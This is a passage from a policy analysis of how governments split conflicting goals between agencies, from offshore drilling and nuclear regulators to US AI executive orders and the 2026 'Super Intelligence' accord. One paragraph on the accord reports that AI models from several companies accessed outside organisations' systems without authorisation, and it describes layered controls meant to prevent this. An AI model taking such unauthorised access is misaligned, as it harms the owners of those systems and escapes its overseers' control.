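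Commenting takes few resources, partly because wildlife biologists already want to know how a dam affects fish. But the agency that decides can ignore the advice, and agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other in public when they expect it to change little.

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, has had something close to a veto over agency rules. Since Reagan, presidents have required agencies to send it their draft rules so that it can check whether the benefits justify the costs. Under Reagan and the first President Bush it had no formal power to reject a rule, but it also reviewed the agencies' budgets, and few agency heads were willing to defy it. In 1983 its officials could not name any rule that an agency had issued over their objection. In 1986 they could name six, each issued because of a court deadline or with White House approval. Under Clinton,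 who was less demanding in this respect, nearly half of the rules that the office reviewed still changed.

Review takes up presidential attention. It works when agency heads believe that the president will back the budget office, and no president can do that for everything. Clinton narrowed the list of rules that needed review, and by 2000 the office was reviewing about a quarter as many as in 1992.

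Reviewers in the 1980s also usually gave less scrutiny to rules that removed regulation than to rules that added it. A budget office working that way would estimate the cost to warehouses of a cap on packing speed, but might never consider how lifting the cap could harm packers. So it matters a great deal which goal the agency with the veto protects.

The Endangered Species Act effectively gives a wildlife agency a veto over other federal agencies' projects, and lets the public enforce it. A federal agency that plans a dam or a timber sale must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which writes an opinion on whether the project would jeopardise a protected species. The planning agency may in theory go ahead against a negative opinion, but anybody can then sue, and a court will almost always stop the project. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save a species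 of fish, although the dam was nearly finished and had cost more than $110 million. Congress later exempted the dam from the law.

Such cases are rare. A 1992 study counted more than 73,000 consultations over five years, of which about 130 found jeopardy and 18, or roughly one in 4,000, ended a project. Critics say the service bends to political pressure and understates the harm. Agencies may also drop their worst plans before consultation starts, and the figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

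This model causes delays, takes up staff time and leads to lawsuits, and the veto depends on someone being willing to sue to enforce it. For packers, that would probably be a union. In a warehouse without one, the inspectorate might issue an opinion that nobody enforces.

### Carrigan's test of mixed missions

Economists and political scientists recommend dividing conflicting goals between agencies more often than any other remedy, but much of the evidence for it consists of stories about agencies that failed. In his dissertation *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan (2012) tested the idea on 144 US federal agencies. He classed 38 as multiple-purpose regulators, which regulate an activity and also have a separate, non-regulatory task.

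The performance scores come from ratings that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to nearly all federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used the part of each rating that measures whether a programme achieved its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes into one score per agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
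|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does nothing else | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| These two types together | 106 | 56.9 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

If mixed missions made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 47.9 and 56.9 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time (*p* = 0.017). The gap is about 9.5 points after controlling for funding and political leaning, and is unchanged when Carrigan compares agencies within the same government department. The estimate is fairly imprecise, since the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 17 points.

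Multiple-purpose regulators did about equally badly on regulation (49.0) and on their other work (48.2). This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that such agencies neglect safety to pursue their other task. Carrigan also looked at agencies that combine one of six other kinds of programme, such as research or grants, with different work. Of these, only agencies that provide services directly to the public did significantly worse.

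For a drafter of AI law, the score is weak evidence about safety outcomes. It measures whether a programme met goals that the agency and the budget office had set, so modest goals make a high score easier to get. A review of Carrigan's book for the Cato Institute notes that a heavy-handed regulator might score well for efficiently destroying an industry. The score also can't reveal much about goals that nobody managed to measure, which are the ones Biber expects agencies to neglect.

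Politics also affected the ratings, with more conservative agencies scoring higher under Bush. The difference in political leaning between the Department of Labor and the Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of mixed missions. Carrigan controls for political leaning, but its effect still weakens confidence in the scores.

More seriously, he could not compare agencies before and after a split, because the budget office did not rate every programme every year. The 9.5 points therefore do not predict how much an agency would gain from being divided. Congress may well combine tasks that are hard to separate, and agencies could do such tasks badly under any structure.

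Carrigan also tested whether confusion among staff explains the gap. In federal surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29.1% of employees at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they understood how their job related to the agency's aims, against 32.3% elsewhere. Agencies whose staff understood this better did perform better, but accounting for it only reduced the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2. Within departments, it made no difference. As far as one survey question can measure it, confusion explains only a small part of the gap.

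His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. An agency would face this conflict if it subsidised warehouse software and inspected the vendors, but not if it inspected the vendors and published employment statistics.

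### When separation is worse

Carrigan's dissertation does not recommend splitting conflicting goals between agencies in every case, mainly because the tasks behind those goals can depend on each other. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), his formal model of the choice, also leads to the conclusion that combining competing missions does harm, but separating them can do more harm if the tasks need coordination.

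A much simpler calculation than his, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a job succeeds only if two tasks go well and their results fit together. Two separate agencies each do their task well 90% of the time, but the results fit only 70% of the time. A combined agency is more confused and does each task well 80% of the time, but the results fit 95% of the time.

- Separate: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 57%
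- Combined: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 61%

The combined agency does slightly better. If the results did not have to fit together, the separate agencies would do much better, at 81% to 64%. The two arrangements do equally well when separate agencies fit their results together about 75% of the time. The better choice therefore depends on how much two agencies would need from each other and how reliably they would get it, neither of which can be learned by reading their goals.

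In the model, if an agency is wrong about which goal politicians value more, leaving it uncertain can help. This is presumably because an unsure agency hedges instead of fully pursuing the wrong priority.

### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in US waters at the time of the 2010 Gulf oil spill. The agency also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. Giving one agency all three jobs looks like an obvious mistake.

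The Minerals Management Service was created in 1982 to combine work that had been split between two agencies. Until then, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties. The House Appropriations Committee complained that this division caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". An independent commission found that poor royalty collection was costing the government several hundred million dollars a year, and considered the Geological Survey too focused on science for the job. The Interior Secretary then moved the offshore work and royalty collection into the new agency.

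Managers in that agency kept the accountants apart from the engineers. Most of the royalty staff worked near Denver and most of the offshore staff along the Gulf coast. This protected each group from the other, but when an oil company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the correction on, and the royalty staff might not find out for years. One division, however, handled both leasing and safety regulation, because both relied on the same environmental studies.

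In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service, which handled offshore leasing, safety and revenue collection, because its missions conflicted. The revenue office moved out within months, almost intact. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011 because staff in the two functions depended heavily on each other.

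Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue did much to weaken safety regulation, because the two groups worked so far apart. He accepts that leasing and safety conflicted, but argues that politicians and public opinion pushed the agency towards drilling more than its structure did. The budget partly supports this. Congress cared intensely about royalties, which are easy to count, and between 1983 and 1997 the offshore division's budget fell by 38% in real terms while revenue collection got more money. This conflict between goals took place in Congress, so splitting the agency would not have removed it. The budget cuts are also a weak explanation for the spill, because the offshore budget had recovered to its 1986 level by 2009.

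Reorganising a regulator also does not change whom it hires. Government investigators found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted lunches, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they inspected. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms.

In July 2026 the Trump administration recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed key reforms made after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading lawmakers had already warned that it could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The new agency quickly took a step towards the first US sale of offshore leases for critical minerals (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore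 Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). In August the Department of the Interior proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic through the agency, promising both "American Energy Dominance" and strong safety oversight.

The merger may not be to blame for the Arctic proposal, which was the Trump administration's second attempt to relax Arctic drilling rules (Anchondo, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, 2026). The first came during Trump's first term, when leasing and safety still had separate bureaus. Later in the month of the new proposal, the agency's acting director announced a move to Halliburton, an oilfield services company (Patteson, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, 2026), but a separate safety bureau could also lose its director this way.

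### Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. After years of complaints that its safety regulation was too weak, Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Five years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited its staff from the old one. The split had settled who promotes nuclear power, but the safety regulator's own legal mandate determines how much cost it may impose on nuclear power.

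Japan kept the two roles together for longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdown in March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for the agency's closeness to the power companies. A second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, could only advise. In 2012 the government replaced both with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry.

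These cases fit the theory that an agency that promotes an industry will inspect it poorly, but people chose them because something had gone wrong. Combined agencies that did their job well rarely face hearings. Reorganising is also an attractive response to a disaster because ministers can announce it within weeks, whether or not the agency's structure was the cause.

### Who promotes, checks and blocks AI

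Governments have put most of their new AI bodies inside departments that also promote AI:

| Body | Who promotes AI | What the body checks | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, partly through the Office itself | General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots | The Commission |
| National fundamental-rights authorities (Article 77 of the AI Act) | Other parts of government | Documentation of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority |
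| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department, its parent | Security risks of models, by agreement with developers | Not the Center |
| UK AI Security Institute | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its parent | Security risks of models, by agreement with developers | Not the Institute |

The EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, comes closest to the old nuclear agencies. The Commission's founding decision of January 2024 requires it both to supervise general-purpose models and to support the development and use of trustworthy AI that makes the EU more competitive. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine those who refuse. It also gives European developers access to publicly funded supercomputers. The Commission therefore supports and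 restrains the same companies, a combination that Carrigan's later article found harmful.

A defender could reply with Carrigan's other argument, that both jobs need the same scarce engineers. That is a good reason for officials to share knowledge about models, but a much weaker reason for them to work under the same leadership, because allocating supercomputer time requires little from the people who test for dangerous capabilities.

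The AI Act adds a commenting body, a scientific panel of independent experts that can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission selects the experts and decides whether to act on their alerts.

For software that ranks job applicants, the important bodies are national. Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain a vendor's documentation. If the documentation is not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The market authority can order a system off the market, and it must consult the rights authorities before acting against one that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. This division is sensible in principle, because equality lawyers are experts in discrimination and the market authority in products. But the rights authorities cannot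 block the software under the Act, so an equality body that objects to the ranking tool's 0.60 selection ratio has to persuade the market authority or use whatever powers it has under discrimination law.

The US and UK bodies cannot block anything, so they are not regulators. Conflicts between their goals affect what they test and publish. In June 2025, the US Commerce Secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it industry's main government contact for testing and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The second task gives it some reason not to publish findings that foreign regulators could use. When the UK government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, which leaves the hiring tool to other authorities.

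Developers let these bodies test models voluntarily, and might share less if the bodies could block a release. A legislature could solve that by making access compulsory. It could then also move the testers out of the ministry that promotes the industry, with little loss of coordination, since testers and trade promoters seldom need each other's results.

None of the four would normally examine software that only sets a packing pace. That is a job for a labour inspectorate, which in most countries has no duty to promote software. Competitiveness and safety are therefore already split between agencies here, and the split seems worth keeping.

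Dividing up worker protection would be riskier. For example, a labour inspectorate might require a camera that watches a forklift driver for signs of fatigue, while a data protection authority forbids it. Each would be applying its own mandate consistently, but the employer would face incompatible orders. The driver's safety and privacy depend on the same camera, so this conflict is more like the one between offshore leasing and safety than the one between subsidies and inspection. The two authorities could jointly decide what the camera may record and who may see it, though drivers would have to wait longer for a decision.

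## Executive orders in the United States

When two US federal agencies give an employer incompatible orders, the president, who usually oversees both, can settle the dispute with an executive order. Congress has passed few laws on AI, so presidents have made much of federal AI policy through executive orders.

Executive orders on AI usually list several goals without ranking them, and conflicts between the goals are resolved in the tasks that follow. Each task specifies which agency must act, by when, whom it must consult and sometimes what it may not do.

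Suppose a president wants an executive order on software that sets the packing pace in warehouses, and two draft versions share a preamble promising both AI leadership and protection for workers. One version gives the Secretary of Labor 180 days to recommend limits on packing speed, after consulting unions. The other gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to list state limits on packing speed that burden industry, after consulting the president's AI adviser. Packers would prefer the Labor version, and software vendors would prefer the Commerce version.

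These are the main AI orders since 2019:

| Order | Date and president | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 13859 | February 2019, Trump | Direct more federal research, data and computing to AI |
| 13960 | December 2020, Trump | Follow nine principles when the government uses AI |
| 14110 | October 2023, Biden | Carry out dated tasks under eight principles (revoked January 2025) |
| 14141 | January 2025, Biden | Offer federal land for AI data centres (revoked July 2025) |
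| 14179 | January 2025, Trump | Undo actions that hinder AI dominance |
| 14277 | April 2025, Trump | Teach AI in schools and expand AI apprenticeships |
| 14318 | July 2025, Trump | Speed up permits for data centres |
| 14319 | July 2025, Trump | Buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral |
| 14320 | July 2025, Trump | Promote exports of American AI |
| 14363 | November 2025, Trump | Build a federal AI platform for science, the "Genesis Mission" |
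| 14365 | December 2025, Trump | Challenge state AI laws |
| 14409 | June 2026, Trump | Test models' hacking abilities, if developers agree |
| 14434 | September 2026, Trump | Replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" |

### Order 14110 and its dated tasks

Biden's Executive Order 14110 told agencies to follow its eight principles "as appropriate", so the principles alone determined very little. Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 requirements in the order, spread across about fifty federal bodies.

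Where safety conflicted with innovation, the order required disclosure. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and include the results of tests for dangerous abilities. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers could still release a model whatever its test results.

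Section 6, on workers, gave the Secretary of Labor 180 days to consult unions, workers and others and publish best practices for employers on job losses, job quality and the use of data about staff. The Secretary also had to explain how wage law applies when software monitors employees. Another section required guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring.

The Labor Department published all of this in 2024:

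- In April, guidance on wage law made clear that monitoring software does not decide which hours count as work. An employer may owe a packer pay for minutes that the software logged as idle.
- Also in April, guidance for federal contractors held them responsible for discrimination by hiring software, even if a vendor had built it.
- In May came eight principles for AI developers and employers, chief among them that workers should have a real say in how AI affects them.
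- In October the department added detailed best practices, including advice to bargain in good faith with unions over AI and electronic monitoring.

None of these documents limited the packing pace. The principles and best practices were advice, and Order 14110 only told other agencies to consider encouraging employers to adopt them.

In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 tasks due in the first year. This was the administration's own count, and it was generous, because the Labor Department published its principles nearly three weeks late. Completing a task also usually meant publishing a document. The count is good evidence that agencies follow instructions with deadlines, but it does not measure whether any workplace became safer.

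### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it never finalized the rule. The Labor Department soon warned readers that its AI guidance might no longer reflect current policy.

The guidance for federal contractors lost its legal basis a day later, on 21 January, when Trump revoked Order 11246. President Johnson had signed that order in 1965 to ban job discrimination by federal contractors, and presidents of both parties had kept it for 59 years. An executive order can therefore outlast many statutes, but any president can revoke it.

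In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but the new rules still required minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment and human oversight, for "high-impact" uses. New officials seem to have kept these safeguards because they found them useful, even though the executive order behind them had been revoked.

### Dominance as the test

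Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), came three days after the revocation of Order 14110. It declared a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the earlier order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

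This comes closer to a priority rule than anything in Order 14110, but it applied only to older measures. Officials were instructed to remove Biden-era safeguards that they found hindered AI companies, but not to look for gaps that left workers unprotected. The order also gave officials 180 days to write a plan, which the administration published in July 2025 as its AI Action Plan.

The July 2025 order on language models reversed another of Biden's goals. Order 14110 had made equity one of its principles and treated biased AI as a danger to civil rights. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the July order as keeping models with "ideological biases or social agendas" out of the federal government. A vendor that adjusted its model to treat groups more equally could therefore have followed federal policy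 in 2024 but violated it in 2025, depending on the adjustment.

The orders still addressed workers, but in a different role. Order 14277 directed the Secretary of Labor to expand apprenticeships in AI-related occupations. That helps people who want to work with AI, but not a packer whose pace is set by software.

### The order against state AI laws

With little federal law on AI, state legislatures have passed their own. Trump signed Order 14365, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025 to stop the laws he considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through other levers:

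1. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States on that list would lose access to certain funds from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.
4. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state could then keep its money by agreeing not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts.
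5. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
6. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The Federal Communications Commission's 90-day period starts only once Commerce has published its list, so a delay at Commerce delays the disclosure standard too.

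Some of these tasks dictate the agency's conclusion. The broadband notice "must" describe how differing state laws undermine the programme, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when state laws are overridden, which assumes that some are. Order 14110 usually told agencies what to study and left the findings open. Telling an agency what to conclude makes policy more consistent, but courts may reject the conclusion. Since the *Loper Bright* ruling, judges owe little deference to an interpretation that an agency adopted on instruction.

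The order's main example of a harmful law is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which as passed in 2024 covered AI used in hiring. According to the Federal Register text, such a law "may even force AI models to produce false results". The ranking tool with two settings shows why this claim is hard to apply. Setting 2 narrows the gap between groups A and B but agrees with the recruiters slightly less often. That makes its results less accurate only if the recruiters judged group B fairly. A ranking of applicants predicts who will do the job well, and nobody knows how well the people the employer never hired would have done it.

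Section 8 of the order requires the president's advisers to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws, except lawful ones on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exceptions ends with "other topics as shall be determined", so more can be added. Workers are not on this list, nor on an earlier one, under which the national framework should protect children, copyright and communities and prevent censorship.

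The exceptions, including the one for child safety, limit only the proposal to Congress. The sections on lawsuits and funding do not exempt child safety laws, so the task force could challenge one if the Attorney General thought it unlawful. This may be unlikely, since suing to strike down a child safety law would be unpopular.

The order also requires officials to consult the special adviser on AI and crypto, the advisers on science and economic policy, and the president's counsel, all of whom work in the White House. It gives the Secretary of Labor no role, whereas Order 14110 had required the Secretary to consult unions and workers before writing the best practices.

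### The March 2026 legislative framework

The administration released its proposal to Congress, a four-page framework, in March 2026. It is not an order and is not legally binding, but it gives the clearest account of how the administration would resolve conflicts between goals in a permanent law. It covers seven areas: children, communities, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, workforce training and the override of state laws.

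The framework's most specific protections are for children. It asks Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and to let states keep enforcing their general child protection laws. It proposes one national standard for industry, sandboxes in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and no new federal regulator for AI. The White House also wants non-regulatory training programmes for workers and studies of how AI changes the tasks in their jobs.

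Under one of its limits, states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without AI. This matters a great deal to packers. In most states a supervisor may set a fast packing pace, so a state law that capped the pace only when software sets it would be vulnerable. A cap that applied no matter who or what set the pace would be safer. California already has such a law. Since 2022 it has barred large warehouses from imposing quotas that keep workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, whether a person or a program calculated the quota.

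The administration's argument for the limit is reasonable, since it is odd to ban software from doing what a manager may do. But software can increase the scale of a harm. A supervisor can time a few packers an hour, while the software can time all of them all day and raise the target whenever they meet it. A legislature might sensibly regulate the software because it makes a previously rare practice easy.

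The four texts compare as follows:

| Text | Workers | Children | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | Guidance on pay and hiring, voluntary best practices | Measures against AI-generated abuse images | Reports on the largest models, support for research |
| Order 14365 (2025) | Not mentioned | State laws exempt from the proposed federal override | Lawsuits and funding conditions against burdensome state laws |
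| March 2026 framework | Training and studies | Age checks and safety features, state protections kept | One national standard, no new regulator |
| Order 14409 (2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Voluntary testing, help with cyber defence |

### Pairing innovation with security

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its policy section commits the government to promoting AI innovation and security together by "working collaboratively with the private sector".

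The two goals support each other in much of the order. AI that finds software flaws helps a hospital fix them, so agencies must give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to defensive tools. The Treasury must organise a clearinghouse where companies and government work together to find flaws and distribute fixes. Both measures give AI companies customers and make networks safer.

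The conflict arises when a developer is about to release a model that is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Section 3 deals with this in steps:

1. Several agencies design a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
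3. A developer may ask the government whether its model meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

The government cannot delay the release at any of these steps. If the NSA found on day 29 that a model could break into power stations, the order would not allow it to stop the developer. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could sign an order without this clause. For now, though, the clause resolves the conflict in favour of release whenever the developer and the government disagree.

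An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. The White House postponed a planned signing, and the final version set the limit at 30 days. Because the order says "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum, a developer could offer a single day and still comply. With a shorter period, a developer loses less time to its rivals, but testers are less likely to find an ability that appears only after long experimentation.

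The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and can test a model against methods that no company is allowed to see. But it also breaks into foreign systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for that work. The NSA resembles the multiple-purpose regulators that did worse in Carrigan's data, except that its second task is to use the product rather than to promote the industry. Under the order, confidentiality and use restrictions limit what the government may do with a model. Agencies and developers were to work out these restrictions in the voluntary framework.

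That framework was due within 60 days, by Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that it was finished and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, and the White House had not published it by 10 September. The threshold is also secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike.

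Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations was a poorer measure of danger than the NSA's tests, because a model's size doesn't determine how dangerous it is. But the threshold was public, and any developer could calculate before training whether a model would cross it. The NSA's tests measure the abilities that matter for cyberattacks, but they lack that openness. They also cover only hacking, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

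### The September 2026 accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

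1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, including in cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

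The promise about outside systems responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team might have prevented that, but this would also depend on directors being willing to delay a product while rivals release theirs.

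The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". According to the accord's text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

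NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." The Canadian government makes the same argument. But trust gives a company a reason to be safe only if customers can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board, so the accord helps customers do this only if the findings also reach them.

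A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated companies that break their published privacy promises as deceiving consumers, and it could try to do the same with safety promises. But under the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, the president can dismiss the commissioners at will, and Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves.

Trump also signed Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that day. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on websites and in reports and other official documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions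 for goals that people set. The term therefore also applies to ordinary software, such as a program that ranks warehouse job applicants.

The change of name leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they are. But Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that organisations must now manage two vocabularies that may not always refer to the same systems. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. The definition could matter more than the name, because a narrower one would remove some systems from the laws that use it. If Congress reserved the term for the most powerful models, ordinary hiring software could fall outside any federal law that relied on it.

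On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He said it would contact consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), whose list does not include unions.

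### How well orders settle conflicts

Speed is the strongest argument for executive orders. Agencies had the voluntary framework ready about two months after Trump signed Order 14409, and the Labor Department issued its wage guidance within six months of Order 14110. By contrast, the EU AI Act's rules for hiring software will not apply until more than three years after the Act's adoption. An order also makes it clear who is responsible for a task, such as the Attorney General for setting up a task force within 30 days, while a strategy that promises "trustworthy AI" makes nobody in particular responsible.

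Orders can also be fairly coherent while one president is in office. Trump's orders have consistently favoured industry over regulation since January 2025, and a federal official choosing between a faster release and a longer test would have little doubt which the president prefers. Orders become inconsistent when the president changes. Biden's officials wrote guidance against biased hiring software, but Trump's officials treat one state's ban on such bias as an obstacle to truthful AI.

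A supporter could argue that a new president should be able to reverse executive orders easily, because elections should change policy and AI changes every few months. That is a good argument for tasks such as testing methods, which agencies need to update often. It is less convincing for workplace protections, because a company that expects the next president to withdraw the advice on monitoring has little reason to redesign its software now. Advice that a president can easily withdraw may therefore have little effect even while it is in force.

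Orders 14110, 14365 and 14409 all contain a clause that rules out rights enforceable against the government, so the people they are meant to protect cannot sue to enforce them. In practice, the clause limits some parties more than others. A state that loses broadband funding can still sue by arguing that the agency broke the statute behind the programme. A developer could have challenged Biden's reporting duty by arguing that the Defense Production Act did not allow it. But a worker who got no protection because the Labor Department missed a deadline would usually have no statute to rely on, since only the order required the department to act.

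Presidents can reach employers more directly through federal contracts, as Johnson did in 1965. An order could require every company that sells to the government to limit the packing pace or to let workers see the data that software collects about them. The order would need a basis in procurement law, and contractors would probably challenge it. It would cover only part of the workforce, and the next president could revoke it, but while it was in force, employers that ignored it would risk losing their contracts.

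## National AI strategies

National AI strategies, like Canada's, tend to present their goals as mutually reinforcing and leave them unranked. Many of their promises also lack the agency and date that an executive order usually names. Officials choose between the goals later, when they decide which promises get money, a deadline, a responsible minister or a law.

### Four signs of a real priority

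Those four decisions are usually public, so a reader can work out how a strategy actually ranks its goals without relying on its preamble. To do this, the reader picks two goals that conflict over a decision, lists what the government has promised on each, and checks every promise for the four signs. For the warehouse software, the two goals are competitiveness and worker protection.

| Sign | What counts | What doesn't |
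|---|---|---|
| Money | A new sum for this goal, such as £20 million for workplace inspectors | A sum that ministers had already announced |
| Deadline | A date and a result that outsiders can check, such as a limit on packing speed by June 2027 | "In due course" |
| Responsible minister | One person who has the necessary powers and must answer for failure | "Government will work with partners" |
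| Law | A duty or power that binds someone, such as an employer | A principle or a voluntary code |

Laws usually last longest, so they should count most when signs of a government's priorities conflict, unless nobody enforces them. Funding runs out, a missed deadline may only embarrass a government, and a minister can lose the job in a reshuffle.

Inferring a government's priorities from what its AI strategy covers and funds can be misleading. A strategy may leave out factory safety because an older law already covers it. A small budget doesn't prove low priority either, since writing a limit on packing speed costs far less than building a data centre. The best evidence is therefore a case in which two goals conflicted and the government had to give up some of one.

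### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. According to the government's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, its premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the most. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The plan promises a "worker-first" agenda, though none of its pillars is dedicated to workers. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists benefits for American workers as the first of the plan's three guiding principles. According to the Department of Labor, two sections of the plan concern the workforce, one on empowering workers and one on training people to build AI infrastructure. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, summarises the agenda as AI education, rapid retraining and research hubs that monitor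 AI's effects on jobs. In *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), lawyers say the plan leaves out discrimination, pay and other legal issues that AI raises at work.

The four signs look like this:

| Sign | Competitiveness | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1.9 billion on offer for the electricity grid, $400 million for remotely controlled laboratories | About $50 million in retraining grants |
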